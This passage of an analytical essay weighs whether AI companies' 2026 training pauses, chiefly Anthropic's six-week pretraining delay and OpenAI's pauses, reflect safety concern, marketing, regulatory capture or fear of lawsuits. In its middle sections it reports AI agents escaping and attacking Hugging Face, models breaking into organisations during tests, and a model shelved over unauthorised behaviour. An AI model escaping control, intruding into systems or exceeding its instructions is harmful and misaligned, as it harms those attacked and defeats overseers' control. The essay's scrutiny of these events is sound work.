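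Anthropic's defence would be that stopping alone might leave the lead to less careful companies. If it had come to believe that, rewriting the promise was more honest than keeping it and ignoring it. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and people who relied on the promise could reasonably have thought that it took competition into account. The revision shows that the pledge did not bind the company in any sense that mattered to outsiders, because Anthropic could change it whenever keeping it looked like a mistake and face only some criticism.

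### OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped

OpenAI paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Path to Astra*, the company said it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training environments at about the same time.

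Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited these pauses to AI employees' July letter. It quoted a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act "proactively", before they lost control of anything. The timing matters for judging motive, because a company whose agents have just attacked someone might stop because it fears another attack or because its lawyers have told it to.

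When OpenAI paused training again in September, after another escape, it said it would resume once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

By then, TechRadar's complaint that no company had named a forthcoming model it would delay was out of date. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a better signal than pausing training, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and gave up the revenue from selling it. Outsiders could see that the model was not on sale, but not whether OpenAI's chips had stopped training.

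Still, almost any developer would hesitate to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions, because customers don't want one and might sue. Shelving the model is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI cared about the danger, though releasing it would have been strong evidence that it didn't. OpenAI also left itself to judge when it was confident enough to resume training, so outsiders couldn't check whether the condition for ending the pause had been met.

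### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November came closer to what Roon had asked for. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's paragraph about it in full. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. It had therefore moved pretraining "from November to January", mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

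Much of the company's other work went on. UA.News reported that Amodei, in a note to his essay, acknowledged that smaller research projects had continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic also released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But it paused the general release of newer frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quoted Amodei as saying that holding models back had led to "costly delays".

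How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Both could be right, because a product that arrives six weeks late may lose customers to a rival while the research that makes AI more capable continues almost as before.

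Lifland thought more of another measure in the essay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He estimated that if the company kept to this throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The part of the announcement that made the headlines probably did the least to slow anything down. That would suit a company looking for publicity, but Amodei announced both measures in the same essay and didn't choose the headlines.

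The redeployment of staff is better evidence of commitment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company gives up their work on a better product for as long as they stay on safety. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, but that is weaker evidence, because its model weights are among its most valuable possessions and it would want to protect them from thieves even if it had no fear of catastrophe.

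A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. AI companies often miss their own dates. Anthropic had planned to release Opus 3.5 in 2024, but that year Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He didn't give a moral reason for the delay.

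Suppose a company announces 20 safety delays to its training runs. Ten are genuine responses to safety worries, and the other ten are technical delays that it has relabelled. It moves large numbers of staff to safety work in eight of the genuine cases and two of the relabelled ones. A delay that comes with such transfers is then genuine 80% of the time, compared with 50% for all the announced safety delays. These figures are invented, but they show why a company's actions during a pause can be better evidence of its motives than the pause itself.

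Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts. But it also found earlier evidence of the delay in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. In the filing's list of risks, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Misleading investors can be illegal, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something.

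Outside evaluators could settle the remaining questions. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to late October. If Anthropic let such a team see its training schedule and publish what it found, outsiders wouldn't have to take the company's word. However, thezvi thinks developers' promise to give evaluators the same access as employees has "not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because developers want to protect their trade secrets.

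The delay also partly answers a complaint from September. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Anthropic had agreed to take alone was to let others inspect it, while any real slowing depended on other companies and governments. Two months later, Anthropic slowed one part of its work without waiting for them.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, then paused anyway in November. In Fearon's terms, it sank a cost but did not tie its hands. The delay is fair evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose some time late in 2026, when it was competing well, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

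### Four explanations for the pauses

Amodei's first essay on slowing down drew every reading from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to a complaint that he had not gone nearly far enough, as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted. Critics and defenders of the pauses offer four main explanations. Several could be true at once, but each leads one to expect different behaviour:

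| Main motive | What one would expect the company to do |
|---|---|
| Marketing through fear | Talk about the danger when it has something to sell, and avoid losses that customers or investors would notice |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Support rules that cost every company the same amount, and resist rules that weigh most on the leader |
| Legal exposure | Pause after incidents rather than before them, and ask for protection from lawsuits |
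| Concern about the danger | Accept losses that win no praise, let outsiders stop it, and extend a pause if the safety work falls behind |

**Marketing.** An AI company can profit by frightening people, because a product that sounds powerful enough to take over the world also sounds worth buying. Tech Trenches traces this practice to 2019, when OpenAI, whose research team Amodei then led, said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. It adds that every such warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or fundraising event. Amodei published his September essay ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay eleven days after the company's shares began trading.

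The coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn. Tech Trenches lists four from September through November: two product releases, the public filing and the listing. Of the 91 days in those months, 70 fell within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had about a three-in-four chance of looking suspicious.

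The order of events also fits the marketing explanation badly. Before the listing, which raised $81 billion, Anthropic told investors about the delay as a business risk, and Amodei made it a public example of caution only afterwards. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it would have promoted it before the listing. This isn't decisive, since US securities law limits what a company may say in public while it is selling shares, and Anthropic still benefited from a high share price after the sale.

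Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, as Ortutay reported, so the delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. But the rise doesn't prove that they rewarded it. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the essay also drew attention for Amodei's remark that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because its AI looked more useful, whatever they thought of the delay.

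Some critics say AI companies seek regulation that would burden smaller rivals. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit the companies it regulates. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, has called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the same charge about Amodei's proposals. He argues that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let established companies write the rules and shut out everyone else.

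The delay burdened only Anthropic, so this explanation has to be about the laws Amodei asked for in the same essay. Some of them would favour large companies. A $50 million audit would take about 0.3% of the $16.8 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, but it could take up half of a start-up's $100 million investment. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small ones but not those trying to catch up.

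His proposed speed limit would have the opposite effect. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, so the rule would slow the leading company most. A leader that wanted only to hold back its rivals would be unwise to ask for it.

A company's private requests to lawmakers are better evidence of its motives than its essays. In October 2026 the news site Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal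 law in most areas. One of Anthropic's lobbyists had promised to revise the draft, so the company may have changed its mind, or it may have been telling Congress and the public different things.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that Anthropic is capturing its regulators, because capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. His point is a good one about the essays, but Anthropic was promoting its draft in private until someone leaked it, so the episode is the critics' best evidence. The text of the next draft will be better evidence than either side's account of the first.

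Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, including lawsuits from people harmed by its models. It also warned that a serious incident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that cared only about profit would therefore have some reason to be careful, and to want its rivals to be careful too.

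This explains OpenAI's pauses well, since they came after its agents had got loose. It explains Anthropic's November delay less well if Amodei was right that no incident had prompted it. The company had, however, disclosed three break-ins by its models in July. Amodei also wrote that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits for carelessness. An executive who mainly feared lawsuits would be more likely to ask for that protection.

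Fear of lawsuits doesn't discredit a company's decision to pause. Courts make careless companies pay damages partly so that companies will take more care. If the threat of damages led OpenAI to stop training an agent it couldn't contain, the law worked as intended. But this threat could fail to deter companies from risking the worst catastrophes, because nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

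The evidence that Anthropic is motivated by concern about the danger is mixed. The company moved staff to safety work and delayed a training run before anything had gone wrong with it, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block training at AI companies, including his own. But Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when keeping it might have become expensive, and it reserved the decision about when to end the November delay for itself. Amodei has held similar views about the risks since long before he had shares to sell, but his company can have the same worries and still give in to competitive pressure.

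What Anthropic does in January 2027 will be better evidence of its motives than anything in the essay. It will be under pressure to start on time, because Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026 and claims that the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents. If Anthropic starts in January and lets its evaluators publish evidence that its security and alignment have reached the standard it set, the delay will have served the purpose Amodei gave for it. If it starts then but publishes nothing, outsiders will know no more about its motives than they do now. If its evaluators report that the work is behind schedule and it waits until March while Google pulls ahead, it will have made a sacrifice that is hard to explain by marketing, capture or fear of lawsuits.
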